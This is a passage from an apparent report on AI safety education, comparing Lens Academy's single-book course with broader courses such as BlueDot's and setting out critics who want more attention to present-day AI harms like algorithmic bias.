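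Lens acknowledges that the book relies on parables and analogies and doesn't explain the evidence for its claims in much depth, which is awkward for a course that promises depth. Lens also says the book is less successful with people already in AI safety, and suggests this is because it was written for the general public. Another possible explanation is that those people know the counter-arguments. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several published critiques, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

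Besides teaching well, Lens's organisers hope to persuade enough readers for governments to agree on a global pause in developing superintelligence. They therefore accept everyone who signs up and aim to keep the cost of each extra student below $10. BlueDot's five-day alignment course cost about £600 per participant, according to AI Safety Fundamentals, although that figure may include fixed costs that Lens leaves out.

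*Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account, is very positive. The participant had worried that one book would be restrictive, but found that it gave the discussions a common thread and concluded that for newcomers "depth often matters more than breadth". After each reading, students wrote down what they remembered before looking back at the text, then noted which claims they doubted. An AI tutor answered questions and commented on their written work.

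Most of the features this participant praised would work equally well in a broad course. They already thought AI safety was important, so their account is also weak evidence about whether the book persuades newcomers. Another participant, commenting on the launch, said the real value was in the course's structure, not the book. Lens's founder replied that the book wasn't perfect and that the team would probably add other material, especially on the AI safety field and what students could do next.

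Lens's course covers a narrow threat, but Lens Academy listed governance and society's responses among the topics in its June 2026 announcement. It also said there that earlier participants had included machine learning engineers and policy professionals. By this report's definition, the course is closer to a combined course than to an alignment track. An organiser who wants more depth can therefore cover fewer threats and still teach both subjects.

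Lens disagrees with broader courses about whether those courses' students can explain why alignment is hard. This is a question about teaching, and a test could answer it. They also disagree about whether misaligned superintelligence is the central risk. Testing students could not answer that, because it is a question about what AI safety should be for.

### Critics who want a different subject

Other critics think even the broad courses cover too little, because they neglect harms that AI already causes. In the Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics work, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics wanted more attention for problems such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and models trained on artists' work without payment. They were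 criticising the whole AI safety movement, but the article mentions the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum among the resources donors had made available to student groups.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, which funded many of those groups, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, but that it and the larger risks both stemmed from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He added that the more speculative risks weren't getting enough attention from others.

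The point about a common cause is only partly convincing. A lending model may discriminate because it learned something its designers didn't intend, and alignment research might help with that. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them is getting what it intended. The artists need a law or a court ruling, so their complaint is a reason to teach more governance, and a different kind from treaties on computing power.

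BlueDot answered by telling applicants on its AI Safety Fundamentals page that the alignment course did not cover "all possible AI risks and ethical concerns" and focused mainly on catastrophic ones, which it considered unusually important and neglected. It added that many of the same methods could help with other problems. This is a fair answer to an applicant who wanted a course on bias, but it doesn't address Gebru's objection to how much attention catastrophic risks were getting.

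AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, holds a middle position. It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects focusing only on AGI, because highly capable models already need governing. Some courses have moved in this direction. BlueDot's AGI Strategy course now covers authoritarianism, and Barak's class had sessions on jobs and surveillance.

Broader courses attract the opposite complaint. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer asked whether "ML safety" meant protecting humanity from misaligned AI or stopping criminals from hijacking ordinary systems, and wanted the Center for AI Safety to state the problem more clearly. Splitting a course by subject would not settle such complaints. BlueDot's interviewees disagreed about near-term and long-term risks even though they had all studied alignment.
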